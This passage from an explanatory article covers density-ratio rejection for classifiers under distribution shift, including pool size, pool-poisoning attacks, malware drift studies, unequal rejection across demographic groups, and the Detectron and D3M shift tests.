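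If the operator could label part of the pool, it would be better to measure the classifier's errors directly. But in an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a messaging platform trains a classifier on public messages and also uses it on private ones, which privacy rules may prohibit anyone from labelling.

### How large a pool, and how old

Small pools give unreliable ratios. Suppose the operator knows P exactly and uses k = 10. Group D makes up 1% of inputs under P and 12% of test inputs, so its true ratio is 12 and the system should reject it. But a pool of 100 test inputs contains ten or fewer members of D about one time in three, and the system then accepts the group. With a pool of 1,000, this happens about 3% of the time, but a system that receives 100 inputs a day needs ten days to collect a pool of that size.

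If Q changes while the system keeps using an old accepted set, the probability of an accepted mistake can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old Q and the current one. For the classifier in the example, the hard rule limits the test error to 0.05. If Q moves by up to 0.01 in total variation each week, the limit after ten weeks is 0.15. The training rejection rate stays the same because it depends only on P and the accepted set.

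If a new kind of scan first appears after the pool closes, neither the training sample nor the pool contains it. The hard rule accepts x when Q(x) ≤ kP(x), which is true when both are zero, so it accepts the new scan. An operator who uses an old pool to answer single queries therefore needs a separate check that rejects inputs unlike anything in training.

With a large pool, the rule can also miss a short attack. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, and an attacker has an image that the system misclassifies. The image and its near-copies together have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under P. With k = 10, the system rejects these images once they exceed 0.1% of the pool. A pool of one day lets through about ten copies, and a pool of 90 days lets through about 900. Both allow ten a day on average, but with the longer pool the attacker can send all 900 in one hour, when only about 420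 other inputs arrive. About two thirds of the answers in that hour would be wrong, although the error guarantee would still hold over the 90 days.

One remedy is to keep several pools, say for the past hour, day and month, and reject any input whose ratio is above k in at least one of them. If the ratios are accurate, the test error over each period is at most ke. However, each pool can lead the rule to reject almost 1/k of ordinary inputs, so the limit on the training rejection rate rises to 3/k.

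### Malware detection under drift

Malware research has tested how well a rejection threshold carries over from one month to the next, though with confidence and novelty scores instead of density ratios. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested sixteen such scores on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They gave the classifiers 400 newly labelled apps each month. They set the rejection threshold so that it would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months, using the apps' scores but not their labels.

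The target of 400 apps was 11.7% of a month's arrivals on average. Thirteen of the scores rejected between 8.9% and 11.4%, and the other three rejected 12.7%, 16.2% and 23.6%. At the highest rate, analysts could have received twice the work they had planned for. The six-month window still came closer to the target than a fixed threshold or a growing pool.

Rejection often made the accepted answers worse. Herzog and colleagues measure this with F1, which combines the share of malware that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For nine of the sixteen rejection scores, F1 was lower on the accepted apps than on all apps. With identical predictions from one classifier, HCC, one rejection score lowered F1 by 13.3 points and another raised it by 4.1. F1 falls when a rejection score marks borderline detections as uncertain, because the system then withholds correct alarms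 faster than it removes mistakes. F1 on the accepted apps does not count malware that analysts would find among the rejected ones.

One novelty score, CADE, measures an app's distance from the training classes. The classifier got 16.8% wrong among the 1% of apps that CADE ranked as most familiar, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1% over all apps. A density-ratio rule would reject such apps only if they had also become much more common.

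Another classifier, DRMD, learns when to reject as part of its training. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and D'Onghia, 2025) reports that, with rejection, the classifier improved on standard classifiers by 14.49 ± 12.86 in area under time, a measure of performance over the whole test period. In the tests by Herzog and colleagues, DRMD had the highest F1, 43.5%, but rejecting apps with their common threshold method raised this by only 0.1 points. These results do not contradict each other, because the first compares DRMD with standard classifiers and the second compares DRMD with and without the threshold method.

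Herzog and colleagues also note that security scanners in production already quarantine files whose risk score exceeds a preset threshold until an analyst can examine them. This is a form of rejection, but it uses a risk score rather than a density ratio.

### What attackers can do to the pool

An attacker who repeats one misclassified input raises its ratio, so the rule can reject it, as in the earlier experiment with handwritten letters. Spreading the attack over many different inputs keeps each ratio low. With estimated ratios, the limit of ke on the test error then holds only if the distinguisher detects what the attacker's inputs have in common. There is reason to doubt that it would, because in a 2017 study cited by Goldwasser and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial inputs and got past all of them.

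An attacker can also add harmless inputs to the pool to make other inputs look less frequent. In a pool of 10,000 from the five-group example, 1,200 inputs come from group D. If the attacker adds 2,000 inputs from group A, group D falls to 10% of the pool and its ratio falls to exactly 10, so the system starts to accept group D's inputs. The test error for honest users then rises from 0.0039 to 0.0207.

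The opposite attack makes the system reject genuine inputs. Suppose that Q equals P apart from the attack, and that one clinic supplies 1% of all scans. Without the attack, a pool of 10,000 scans contains 100 from the clinic. If an attacker adds 1,001 scans that look like the clinic's, the two groups together make up just over 10% of the pool. Their ratio is then just over 10, and the system rejects every scan from the clinic.

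The 1/k bound on training rejections holds for any Q, so it limits the total harm an attacker can do. With k = 10, the attacker can get less than 10% of ordinary inputs rejected, however many fake inputs the pool contains.

But the bound doesn't limit how unevenly rejections are spread across groups. A group with share g of the training distribution can have a rejection rate as high as 1/(kg), so the bound doesn't protect groups with a share smaller than 1/k. The clinic loses all its answers even though the overall training rejection rate is only 1%. To guarantee the clinic a rejection rate of at most 5% through this bound alone, k would have to be 2,000. The limit on the test error would then be 2,000 × 0.005 = 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

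The soft rule makes the attack harder because it rejects almost nothing at a ratio just above 10. To make it reject half of the clinic's scans, the attacker needs 2,375 fakes instead of 1,001. It can never reject more than 90% of them, because the ratio of a group with a training probability of 0.01 cannot exceed 100. With either rule, the operator can detect the problem by measuring the rejection rate for each clinic on held-out training scans.

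### Unequal rejection without an attacker

The system can reject mostly people from one group simply because the training data contain too few of them. Suppose group D consists of people with dark skin, who appear in 1% of the training photographs but make up 12% of users. With k = 10, the system rejects everyone in group D and nobody in groups A to C, even if the classifier is highly accurate on group D.

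A small change to the training data can reverse the decision to reject a group's inputs without making the system much more accurate on them. If 10 of 1,000 training photographs show people in group D, adding three more lowers the ratio to about 9.3. The system then answers everyone in the group, but three photographs are unlikely to reduce the 14% error rate by much, and accurate answers would take many more.

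Goldwasser and colleagues warn about such cases, citing a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru. It found that commercial programs for classifying gender from photographs were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data consisted mostly of light-skinned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all. They write that PQ learning should not be used there because an unbalanced distribution of rejections can also be harmful. *FairOD* (2020) raises a similar concern about outlier detectors, which can flag members of minorities for being statistically rare when rarity is no sign of crime or fraud.

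Identity checks give some idea of the size of the problem. The United States General Services Administration tested five commercial products that verify identity remotely by using a selfie and a photograph of an identity document. ID Tech's *Two of five IDV vendors show no bias in equity-focused GSA study* reports 3,991 participants. According to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*, the two best products had false-negative rates of 10.5% and 14.3%, with similar results in all demographic groups, while another worked less well for people with darker skin. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) describes the results as preliminary and reports that one product had higher false rejection rates for Black participants. A false negative here is a mistaken failure to match rather than a decision to withhold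 an answer, but the person still has to prove their identity in some other way.

Rejection can also widen accuracy gaps between groups of accepted inputs. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this with confidence thresholds on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one dataset, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the groups were kinds of sentence pairs. When the system went from answering everything to answering half, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 points. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system rejected more.

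Jones and colleagues give a medical example involving fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with chest tubes, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tubes and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet. The classifier can be confidently wrong about them, and a confidence threshold then accepts the mistakes. They found that rejection improved accuracy in every group if training had first made the classifier about equally accurate across groups, but such training requires knowing each training example's group.

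Unequal rejection may also be illegal. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse two hypothetical uses of AI under United Kingdom law, in consumer credit and in predicting reoffending. If a lender's system withholds its uncertain predictions, applicants from under-represented groups are more likely to go to manual review, wait longer and depend on an individual loan officer's judgement. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination even though the threshold is formally neutral. They think it is legally preferable to show every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, but are unsure whether this leads to better decisions. The warning makes sense when an uncertain prediction still contains some information. In a blind spot like group E, the prediction may be no better than chance, so showing it would not help the loan officer.

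### Withdrawing the whole model

An operator can also stop using the classifier when its inputs have changed too much. In the five-group example, this is a poor choice if the operator knows the ratios. With a rejection cost of 0.1, withdrawing the classifier gives an average loss of 0.1 per input, compared with 0.0259 for rejecting only groups D and E. Withdrawal gives a lower loss only if the rejection cost is below 0.005, the error rate among accepted inputs. But estimating the ratios takes a large pool of inputs, while a test for harmful change can work with a few dozen.

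*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* proposes such a test, the Detectron, which derives from Rejectron. For m unlabelled test inputs, the test works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier to give the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the test inputs. Each test input has a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than getting one more training example right.
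2. Set aside the test inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat until there are up to five new classifiers.
3. Record the share of test inputs on which at least one of them disagrees with the deployed classifier.
4. Do the same 100 times with m fresh inputs from P in place of the test inputs. Raise an alarm if the share in step 3 is higher than in 95% of these runs.

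Step 4 sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%. The weights in step 1 replace Rejectron's many copies of each training example, which would be impractical for a large dataset. Training has to stop early because a large neural network can eventually learn to disagree on every input, even when there is no shift. A second version of the test compares how uncertain the classifiers are on average, measured by the entropy of their combined predictions.

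The paper reports tests on three changes in the data that reduced the deployed classifier's accuracy. The first was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar photographs. The second was between hospitals, using the tissue slides in Camelyon17. The third was between groups of heart patients, with training records from Cleveland and Hungary and test records from Switzerland and Long Beach (Ginsberg, 2023, *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*). The probability that a simple neural network ranked a random patient with heart disease above one without it fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

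The next table gives the percentage of 100 test sets in which each method detected the change. The three numbers in each cell are for test sets of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37, 54, 83 | 97, 100, 96 | 24, 57, 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35, 56, 92 | 97, 100, 100 | 45, 88, 100 |
| Distinguisher | 3, 4, 4 | 11, 59, 59 | 15, 51, 98 |
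| Best of the other methods | 33, 52, 74 | 42, 62, 89 | 15, 36, 66 |

The third row shows results for a test based on a distinguisher, the tool that most operators would use to estimate density ratios. On CIFAR-10.1, even with 50 inputs, the test raised an alarm no more often than it would have with no shift. The Detectron did much better because it tests only for changes that leave the classifier's answers in doubt, so it can also ignore harmless changes. Ginsberg's example is blacking out the corners of pictures of handwritten digits, which hardly affects a classifier. An altered picture that never occurs in training has an infinite density ratio, so the hard rule would reject it.

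The result depends on the class of functions the new classifiers come from. If the true boundary is curved and the class contains only straight ones, the classifiers may all agree on inputs they all get wrong. If the class is too flexible, they can disagree even on inputs close to the training data. An operator who runs the test every day with a 5% false-alarm rate should also expect about 18 false alarms a year.

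Withdrawing a model can also affect some people more than others. When the deployed classifier was trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, the Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of people with other skin tones. The paper warns that if a test approves a model for some hospitals but not others, patients at the others may get worse care. It also says, as Goldwasser and colleagues do, that such a test should not be an excuse to avoid collecting more diverse data.

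The Detectron needs the training data and extra training every time it runs, which can be a problem if privacy rules restrict access to patient records. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which needs neither. D3M learns a range of plausible final layers for the network in advance. For each batch of new inputs, it draws many predictions from that range and raises an alarm if the largest disagreement with the deployed classifier is unusually high.

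With 50 inputs, D3M detected 74% of the changes on CIFAR-10.1, 99% on Camelyon17 and 69% on the heart data, where the results varied widely between runs. Nguyen and colleagues describe its performance as similar to the Detectron's. However, they allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures they compared it with came from the earlier paper, where the limit was 5%.

They also tested D3M on stored hospital records, using a model trained on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with increasing numbers of patients from other age groups, its performance fell clearly and D3M detected the change. For live use, they suggest that hospitals log the alarms and have staff review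 them periodically before deciding whether to retrain the model.
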